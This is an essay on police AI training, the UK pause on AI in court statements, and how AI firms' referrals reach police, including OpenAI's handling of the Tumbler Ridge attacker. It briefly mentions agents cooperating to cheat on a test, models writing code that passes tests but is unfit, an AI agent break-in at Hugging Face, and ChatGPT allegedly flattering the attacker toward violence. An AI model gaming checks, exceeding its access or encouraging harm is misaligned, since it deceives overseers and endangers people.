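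Police can also learn about AI as a criminal threat through the College's online course on AI fundamentals. In the United States, the Secret Service runs the National Computer Forensics Institute in Alabama, which trains state and local police, prosecutors and judges to handle digital evidence. An officer who can recover deleted messages from a phone may be able to find a fraudster's conversations with a chatbot, but that skill would be less useful for working out why a developer had switched off a safeguard.

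The College's courses and guidance are for forces that use AI or deal with offenders who use it, and the INTERPOL toolkit is about police use of AI. None of this material teaches how to investigate an AI developer. Lawyers in state attorney general offices and the investigators who work with them need that training most. The National Association of Attorneys General already trains state lawyers in cybercrime and new technology, so it would be a natural place for such a course.

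### The San Francisco roundtable

Some American police agencies have adopted AI without training anyone to use it. In April 2026 the National Policing Institute, a research organisation, held a meeting of police leaders in San Francisco. Its paper *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) reports that 83% of the agencies represented had formally deployed at least one AI tool and 44% had trained nobody in AI. If both figures are right, at least 27% had deployed a tool without training anyone.

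Only thirteen agencies took part, by invitation, and most were from the West Coast. Microsoft, which sells AI to police, hosted the meeting and helped pay for it. Agencies that accept an invitation to discuss AI probably use it more than others do, so 83% is likely too high for the whole country. They may also be more likely to train their staff, in which case the national share of agencies with no training would be higher than 44%.

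The percentages don't fit thirteen agencies either. Eleven out of thirteen is 85%, and ten is 77%. The institute also reports that 61% had a person or committee in charge of AI governance, and the smallest group that could produce all three figures is eighteen. It may have counted people rather than agencies, so an agency that sent three people would count three times. If there were eighteen answers, the 44% represents eight of them. These answers can't be used to estimate how many of the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States train their staff.

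Officers in several New Jersey towns rely on AI to draft incident reports, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026). Officers may also use tools their agency has not approved, such as a free chatbot on a personal phone. In *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?* (2026), Handlogten looked for state or federal rules on this and found none. The FBI's security policy for criminal justice data, updated in June, mentions AI once, in a passage about malware. Local agencies therefore have to write their own rules before they can teach them.

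The National Policing Institute recommends training procurement staff first, then commanders, then supervisors, with training for frontline officers throughout. The US Defense Department also started with procurement, because that is where vendors' claims and rights over data are negotiated. One participant described an agency that had examined the data behind a vendor's claims of success and found a basic flaw in the method. Checking how a company measured its own success is probably the most useful skill that ordinary police training could pass on to an investigation of a developer, because investigators could examine a safety test in the same way.

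The San Diego County Sheriff's Office, the most technically advanced agency in the institute's account, relied heavily on recruitment. It hired an AI engineer around 2019 and now has a technology team of about 80. One of its deputies spent two weekends building a program to transcribe jail interviews, which was expected to cost less than $100,000 a year to run. The institute does not give the program's error rate, which a defence lawyer would want to know if a prosecutor quoted a transcript.

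### The British pause on AI in court statements

In early June 2026, Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, instructed police in England and Wales to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. Several forces had started using commercial tools before anyone had fully assessed them, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

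Accounts of the pause differ on its scope. IBTimes UK describes an order to forces across England and Wales. The Financial Times wrote more narrowly that Murray had intervened at forces that were deploying commercial tools before proper assessment, according to a passage quoted in *Police in England and Wales told to halt AI use*, a Hacker News discussion started by nmstoker. The pause was not a ban on all police use of AI, and the College released its Copilot course less than three months later.

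The pause is weaker evidence about training than it first appears, because the stated problem was untested tools rather than untrained officers. An officer cannot learn on a course how often a tool invents facts if nobody has measured it. According to the discussion started by nmstoker, Murray told the Financial Times that every force would also have a policy on Copilot that says "Check everything that it produces".

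Four months before the pause, Katz (2026), a government spokesperson in the House of Lords, promised in a letter that police AI tools would be "rigorously tested before operational use". The promise covered tools from the government's £115 million programme but did not stop forces from adopting other products themselves.

Training could prevent some mistakes with AI but not others. In 2025 West Midlands Police used Copilot while preparing material on a proposed ban on supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Copilot's output referred to disorder at an earlier match that had never taken place, and nobody caught the mistake. The chief constable at first told MPs that the information had come from a Google search. An officer trained to check sources could have discovered within minutes that there had been no such match. Better records of how the force had used Copilot might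 have prevented the chief constable's incorrect statement to MPs.

In the second case, a detective in Derbyshire is under criminal investigation over claims that he or she told a chatbot to produce case paperwork in ways intended to influence charging decisions. The suspected offence is perverting the course of justice, and the force says it is working with the Crown Prosecution Service, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reports that several rape convictions are under review. There had been no charges by late August. If the allegations are true, a course on responsible use would probably have made no difference, because the detective was not trying to use the tool responsibly. Access controls and saved records of each conversation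 would have been more useful.

TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that in October the police watchdog was investigating a senior Derbyshire officer for alleged gross misconduct involving Copilot. It is unclear whether this is the same person.

The pause does not seem to have ended. Meanwhile, PoliceAI is developing its own tools to prepare and check case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027. The College promised a Copilot "Centre of Excellence" for the autumn, where forces could share advice and lessons. These plans leave little time to find out whether the tools are accurate enough and whether officers check their output properly.

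### Whether there is enough expertise to teach

Official guidance often tells police to have experts evaluate an AI system before using it. Relins and Birks, two researchers at the University of Leeds, argue that for general-purpose AI this means relying on "expertise that does not yet exist". If they are right, a course cannot teach that expertise.

Their argument starts with how older AI tools were built. To build a program that matches faces, engineers had to decide what counted as a correct match, collect labelled examples and measure the errors. This work produced much of the evidence a police force needed to judge the program. With a general-purpose model, someone can write a prompt asking for a summary of a witness interview and use the result the same day, without anyone having to define a good summary or count the bad ones.

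An expert evaluating the tool needs criteria, testing methods and findings from earlier tests. Relins and Birks say that evaluators of general-purpose AI have no agreed criteria, no established methodology and no body of findings that carries over from one use to another, and that hardly anyone has practical experience of solving these problems.

The claim about criteria is partly right. Two careful detectives might summarize the same interview differently, and both summaries could be good. But some errors are factual, such as naming a person who does not appear in the interview. Reviewers can also check a transcript against the recording. It is harder to agree on whether a summary left out something important or made a witness sound less reliable.

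The criteria also depend on the task. *LLM Evaluation* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a brief from a research workshop, lists possible police uses ranging from translating interviews to supporting charging decisions. Translation mistakes are much easier to define than bad charging recommendations. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, also complains in *New standards body needed to stop ‘AI wild west’ in policing* that police AI lacks clear standards. But it wants a new body to set them, which assumes that they can be set.

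Relins and Birks cite an experiment in which AI models wrote code that passed automatic tests but was often unfit for use. They also cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which acknowledged in 2024 that evaluations could not give confident assurance that a system was safe. These are good reasons to distrust a single test score. But much of their evidence on evaluation dates from 2021 to 2025, and methods may have improved since.

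A police force also needs to know only whether officers using the tool make more serious mistakes than officers working without it, not whether the tool is guaranteed to be safe. Researchers could have both groups write statements from the same interview recordings, then ask experienced detectives to mark the statements without knowing which group wrote them. Courts use human-written statements every day, although those have no agreed accuracy score either.

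The claim about evidence is the strongest. A tool that summarises burglary files well may do badly with child protection files, and a new version of the model may behave differently from the last, so last year's test might not apply to the tool a force uses now. Repeating the tests is expensive, which is a good argument for a shared national team. Relins and Birks recommend something similar. They would create an independent regulator for police use of general-purpose AI and pause operational use until there is enough evidence for each task. Their pause would be much broader than Murray's.

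That recommendation weakens their claim that the expertise does not exist. The regulator they propose would need concentrated technical expertise, and they accept that national AI safety institutes have shown this is feasible in the public sector. They also call the evidence needed to end the pause "a concrete and achievable standard". A better conclusion is that few people can evaluate these systems well, and even fewer have tested them on police work.

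Relins and Birks write about tools that police use, so their argument applies only partly to an investigation of a developer. An investigator has to establish what one version of a model did on particular dates, not certify that the model is safe for every future use. METR's investigators did much of this for the Hugging Face break-in without any agreed standard for evaluating AI agents. The lack of criteria becomes a problem again if a court has to decide whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable, unless the developer broke a specific promise that the court can use as the standard.

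### The limits of "check everything"

Training courses depend heavily on human checking, which Relins and Birks also criticise. They argue that to find an error in an AI summary of a long case file, an officer must already know what the file contains or read it herself. Either way, the summary saves little work. If she does neither, she may accept a mistake because the summary is well written.

A short course can teach an officer to catch invented facts in an AI summary by checking each sentence against the file. Omissions are harder to catch. If a summary of 900 pages leaves out one message that supports the suspect's alibi, everything in the summary could still be true, so this check would find no error. She can find the missing message only if she has time to read the file or another way to search it.

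Supervisors face the same difficulty on a larger scale. The National Policing Institute warns that AI could increase the number of reports they have to review, without any change in how they review them. A force that trains supervisors to check AI-assisted reports and then gives them twice as many has probably gained little. It could instead let them review a random sample in depth, and keep the original recordings for them to check against.

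### What a prosecutor could learn in a day

Lawyers can learn to investigate a developer better without becoming engineers. They could learn in a one-day course what an AI agent's log looks like, why the exact version of a model matters, and how quickly a company might delete its records. They could also practise writing a preservation letter and asking for data in a format that an analyst can sort. Such a course might have helped Alabama's lawyers close the gaps in their subpoena to OpenAI.

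Teachers could come from universities, testing organisations, a government institute or developers' former staff. The course would need regular updates, but the basic questions about versions, logs and internal tests would probably change more slowly than the models.

A day's training could help the same lawyers recognise when they need an engineer and collect the right records before she arrives. It would not enable them to work out why 1,200 agents had cooperated to cheat on a test, which takes someone with years of technical experience.

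### Measuring what training changes

The case for training rests mostly on common sense. Neither the National Policing Institute nor the College of Policing offers measurements of how training changed officers' skills or case outcomes. Counting how many people finished the Copilot course would not measure either effect, since an officer can click through ten minutes of slides and learn nothing.

The College could test its course fairly cheaply. It could choose at random which officers take it first, then give everyone the same AI-written summaries with some facts invented and others left out. If trained officers found more of the invented facts than untrained officers but no more of the omissions, the College would know that the course helped and where it fell short. Repeating the test six months later would show how much they remembered.

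The effects of training on real cases would take longer to measure. Prosecutors could record how often they return a case file because of an AI error, and compare forces that trained their officers early with those that did so later. The results would need careful interpretation, because a better-trained force might also report more of its mistakes.

Too few investigations of developers exist for that kind of comparison. An attorney general's office could instead test its lawyers before and after a course by asking them to draft a subpoena for a fictional break-in by an AI agent. Each test would need a different incident, and engineers could score the drafts without knowing which came first. If the drafts written after the course were no better, the office would have good reason to spend its training budget on an engineer's time.

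## Does information from AI companies reach the police in usable form?

Even police who know how to interpret chatbot logs need someone to send them the logs. When a person plans a crime in a private conversation with a chatbot, the police usually depend on a referral, a report from the company about a particular user or suspected crime. A referral passes through several parties and can fail at each one.

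On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. Six of the victims were students and staff at the local secondary school. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

### What OpenAI knew about the attacker

OpenAI described how it handled the account in a letter from its vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

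Other accounts suggest that the decision was less routine. Owen and Hayes (2026) told Canadian ministers in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that the system had flagged the conversations several times that month and that employees had debated a referral. Some of them urged OpenAI's leaders to notify the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI*. The detection system had therefore worked, and the staff disagreed about the threshold for a referral.

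People who were at the shooting have filed more than thirty complaints against OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) reports that the system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". That is hard to reconcile with O'Leary's letter, although the phrase may only be a category name, not a finding that a plan existed. The plaintiffs also allege that executives reviewed the flag and declined to warn Canadian officials. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, citing users' constitutional right to receive information.

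The attacker opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban, and OpenAI discovered it only once the police had named her. The plaintiffs say that she asked more than 100 questions about explosives and modifying weapons between June 2025 and the attack, and that ChatGPT treated them as routine. If so, the detection system later failed as well.

### From the flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as of April, after the company changed it. Automated tools search for signs of harm, and trained reviewers read what the tools flag and the surrounding conversation. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation, which only a small share of cases receive. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

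Reviewers at AI companies can be overwhelmed before they reach the difficult cases. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

Canadian privacy law does not require a company to report troubling behaviour to the police, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. But it allows a company to do so without the user's consent if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that a crime is about to happen, or if an emergency threatens someone's life. US law has a similar exception for emergencies. The law therefore left the choice to OpenAI. In the letter, O'Leary explains the decision by the company's own threshold and mentions no legal obstacle.

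An AI company also needs a police contact to send its referrals to. OpenAI had no Canadian office and agreed to set up direct contacts with Canadian police only after the shooting, when ministers asked for them. In a Brazilian case this year, OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The information reached the right country, but each extra office can add delay, and a threat may be carried out within hours.

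Finally, the police have to decide whether to act. OpenAI knew about the attacker's conversations, while officers in Tumbler Ridge had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms from it. The plaintiffs argue that a referral might have led the police to intervene, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has said that the attack "could have been prevented". That is plausible, because the police would have had nearly eight months to act. It is less certain that a conversation from June would have given them legal grounds to take the guns away again, or that they would have kept watching her until February.

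### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning an attack. An automated screen flags 90% of the planners and only 1 in 10,000 of the other users. That produces 900 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags is correct. Most flags are false, even though the screen rarely flags an innocent user, because innocent users outnumber planners by about a million to one.

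The company could report every flag, make the screen stricter, or have people review the flags first. The table assumes the police need two hours to check each report.

| Invented example | Planners reported | Innocent users reported | Share of reports that are right | Planners missed | Police hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every flag | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% | 100 | 202,000 |
| Stricter screen, which catches 60% of planners and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 others | 600 | 10,000 | 6% | 400 | 21,000 |
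| Original screen, then human reviewers who pass on 80% of correct flags and 1% of false ones | 720 | 1,000 | 42% | 280 | 3,400 |

Reporting every flag would occupy more than 110 officers for a year, and after a few hundred false alarms they would probably stop taking the reports seriously. The stricter screen saves most of that time but misses four times as many planners. Human review does better than either, provided the company pays for it. At ten minutes per flag, it would take nine or ten people working for a year, which a company of OpenAI's size can easily afford. Real conversations might take much longer to review, since a reviewer has to tell a plan from a short story or a joke.

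Police records could improve the odds further. Suppose officers have removed weapons from the homes of one in five planners but only one in 1,000 other users. Among the 1,720 reports that survive human review, about 144 planners and one innocent person would have such a record, so the police would know whom to visit first. In practice, the records would separate the two groups less clearly, because people with a history of police visits may also be more likely to trigger false flags. The Tumbler Ridge attacker would have been among those with a record, but OpenAI could not have known that.

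The example also makes OpenAI's decision in June 2025 harder to judge. A fair judgement depends on how many other accounts looked equally worrying that month, because the warning signs in any one account look obvious after an attack. OpenAI could have referred twenty such accounts to the police with little harm, but referring 20,000 would have sent officers around the world to the homes of thousands of harmless people. OpenAI knows how many there were but does not seem to have published the number.

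### What changed after the shooting

OpenAI had already loosened its referral criteria by the time of the attack. O'Leary wrote that "several months ago" the company had stopped requiring a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before making a referral. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the June account. Global News asked when the change took effect and got no answer. The date matters because a new threshold doesn't affect old cases unless someone reviews them. In March the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to such a review, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI Faces Pressure After Canadian Shooting* (2026). He also agreed to include Canadian experts on privacy, mental health and policing in the company's safety decisions.

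In the letter, O'Leary promised better detection of banned users who return and regular checks of the automated system's thresholds. In April Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

On 30 October OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. That is a manageable number for the world's police forces. Rijo notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say which countries received the referrals or how many led to arrests. Without this information, the public cannot tell whether the new criteria catch more planners or only produce more false alarms. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including these details.

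Canadian authorities have mostly pressured OpenAI. Federal ministers threatened legislation in February, according to *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings* (Osman, 2026). Eby called for a national standard with a minimum threshold for reporting. In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone could be held accountable for what AI does, according to *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026). Canada does not seem to have adopted a legal threshold yet, so OpenAI's own policy is still the main safeguard against a repeat.

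### A reporting duty that already exists

US law has long required companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material on their services to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to police in 170 countries and territories. No similar organization receives reports of violent threats. NCMEC's staff look for the most urgent cases and work out where the offence happened. In 2025, they alerted the police to more than 53,000 cases that needed a fast response, including some about a child in immediate danger.

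NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025. NCMEC classed about 18.8 million as referrals, which usually contain enough for the police to act on, and 4.5 million as "informational", which lack detail or concern images that many people have already reported. The share of usable reports is around 80%, but this is approximate because the two figures add up to more than the total.

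Reports connected with generative AI were far less useful. There were 1.5 million, up from 67,000 in 2024. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of these, and according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, they contained no actionable information. The police could have acted on at most 27% of the AI-related reports. About 182,000, or 12%, involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. In another 133,000, the company gave too little information to show how anyone had used AI.

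Amazon's reports were also misleading. The company had scanned data it planned to use for training AI and found matches with known images of real children. None of its reports concerned AI-generated images, as Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* after Bloomberg had investigated. But Amazon had ticked a box labelled "Generative AI" when reporting the matches, and for six months journalists and politicians took the figures as evidence of a surge in AI-generated images. Many of the matches were probably false, because Amazon had set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little.

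Amazon and NCMEC each blame the other to some extent. Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make its reports actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon chose not to give detail and had left out even the files and their digital fingerprints. Pfefferkorn faults NCMEC because it designed the ambiguous form and had known for at least a year that companies used the box to mean different things, and faults Amazon because it could have cleared up the confusion in two sentences.

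Companies often fail to label AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in the reports, while the companies had marked about 11,000. Without a label, a detective may search for a child who does not exist, or may not notice that someone has altered a photograph of a real child.

A legal duty to report does not guarantee a usable report. US law punishes companies that knowingly fail to report but lets them decide most of what a report contains, so a cautious company has good reason to send too much and little reason to explain it. If Canada sets a threshold for reporting threats of violence, it should also specify what a referral must contain, such as the dates, the user's likely location and the reason for concern.

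Publicity may have helped improve the worst reporting. NCMEC names the companies most of whose reports lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. The 2025 list included Amazon's AI division, xAI and the chatbot company Character Technologies. NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon's AI division and xAI in early 2026, soon after Bloomberg's story about Amazon.

The police also need enough people to handle the reports. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company alone sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Most of the work on these cases is ordinary detective work, such as tracing an account and searching a home, so ten more child protection officers would probably help more than one more AI engineer.

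### Published reports on misuse

Developers also publish reports on how criminals and governments misuse their products. In February 2026 OpenAI described a group that used ChatGPT to advertise a fake dating service to Indonesian men and probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. Other users had posed as law firms and US law enforcement to target people who had already been defrauded, according to Sophia (2026) in Reuters. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a network of accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute based in Israel. The company started by looking into a few social media posts and found a much larger operation.

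These reports are useful for prevention. A bank can warn its customers about a new trick, and a fraud squad that recognises the dating scam in its own files knows which company to ask for records.

AI companies' public reports are less useful as evidence, because they usually leave out the account details a detective needs and may appear months after a fraud victim's money has gone. Police can request the records but rarely do. OpenAI received 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, of which 146 sought the content of conversations and 28 were emergencies. Some forces may not realise that a suspect's chatbot account could be worth asking about, and a short training course could fix that.

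The company also chooses which cases to publish. It is more likely to report that it banned a Russian network than that its investigators missed a case for a year. The number of published cases is therefore not a reliable guide to how common AI-enabled crime is.

### The attorneys general's task force

Regular meetings could give officials and developers a way to share what neither would publish. In November 2025, the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown, set up a task force with OpenAI and Microsoft. The task force will identify emerging problems and develop safeguards for developers to follow, according to the North Carolina Attorney General's announcement, *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown* (2025). Duffy reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft team up with state law enforcers* that the founders expected other states and companies to join.

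The task force's priorities also include a standing forum, according to State AG Report's *AGs Launch Bipartisan Task Force to Build Smart Safeguards for AI*. Participants in such a forum could settle practical matters, such as whom a detective should call at night and what format the logs should come in. They could also agree on a standard referral form, so that the states would avoid the trouble NCMEC had with its checkbox.

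The task force does not seem to have published any safeguards in its first year. Its members may have exchanged useful information in private, but there is no public evidence of it. Nine months after the task force launched, fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and they still took many of their facts from the news. Even when meetings are friendly, a company has little reason to volunteer damaging facts to officials who may sue it. The officials also have to be careful that the company cannot use a safeguard they helped to write as a defence.

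### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and a lower threshold for reporting would send more of those conversations to the police. The Gentle Light's *AI needs clearer standards and transparency, not more police reporting* summarises an opinion article arguing that Canada should demand transparency and consistent standards from AI companies instead of wider reporting. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts may stop talking about them if he expects the police to come. A visit from armed officers can also cause serious harm when the person is in a mental health crisis.

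The Brazilian case shows how severely a referral can affect the person it concerns. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and then had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent. The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a man in jail for writing about something he would never have done. The police could hardly ignore it while they tried to find out which was true.

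OpenAI's systems already scan these conversations and its staff already read some of them, so users have lost part of their privacy before any referral. But a referral can have more serious consequences, because the police can arrest someone, while a company can only close an account. Keeping the threshold narrow would better address the privacy concern. A rule limited to serious threats to life would exclude drug use, petty theft and political opinions, and it could require the police to delete a referral that came to nothing.

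Some cases do not need the police. OpenAI can alert parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, and in April it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact. A crisis team or a relative may handle a suicidal user better than an officer would. These options protect less against someone who wants to hurt others, since he is unlikely to name a contact who would stop him.

Governments also have a legal reason to be cautious about requiring companies to search private conversations for signs of crime. If the United States did so, courts might treat the companies as agents of the government, which generally needs a warrant to search. Defendants could then try to have the evidence thrown out. The law on child abuse material avoids much of this problem by requiring companies to report what they find but not to search for it.

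### Who decides what the police learn

Eby objects that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no consequences for failing to meet them. One developer could report a conversation that another would not. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that enforceable duties are needed to close the gap between OpenAI's promises and its actions.

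The company's best answer is that somebody has to sort the flags, and only the company can see them all. If a government set a vague threshold with heavy penalties, developers might protect themselves by reporting nearly everything, as Amazon did. This is a good argument for letting companies sort the flags but a weaker one for letting them choose the standard. EU law already requires online services that host users' content to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, but it is less clear whether this covers a private conversation with a chatbot.

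Canadian officials have discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide which ones the police should see. That would take the decision away from a company that may be worried about its reputation, but it would also let more strangers read private messages, most of which are harmless. An outside auditor could check the company's decisions more cheaply by examining a random sample of the cases that OpenAI reviewed and chose not to refer. If 5 cases in a sample of 500 clearly met the threshold for referral, that would suggest the company was wrongly holding back about 1% of the cases it didn't refer. The public can't learn that rate from a count of referrals.

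Companies also influence what the authorities learn about the companies themselves. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February about its policies and ChatGPT's conversations with the attacker. The company did not comply, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce the information in September, and OpenAI asked a court to review the order. OpenAI is entitled to do that, and the order may turn out to be too broad. According to O'Leary's letter, the company is cooperating with the separate police investigation. But eight months after the first request, the commissioner's office, despite its legal powers, was still waiting for records that OpenAI could have found quickly.

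The families' lawsuits have revealed more. OpenAI lost a bid to keep the attacker's chat logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. In December, NPR reported on court documents that quoted the logs without redactions for the first time. In the passages the plaintiffs quote, ChatGPT flattered the attacker and told her that an attack would make her famous. Plaintiffs choose the worst passages, and a court has yet to consider the rest. But an investigator who had seen only the user's messages would not have seen how the chatbot encouraged the attacker.

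The Brazilian farmer's lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators his client's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the police received no evidence about the product. The replies could help either side. For example, if the chatbot kept steering the conversation towards violence, the user would look less dangerous and the company more responsible. A law could require every referral to include both halves of the conversation. OpenAI's reviewers already assess flagged messages in the context of the surrounding conversation, so including the replies would take almost no extra work.
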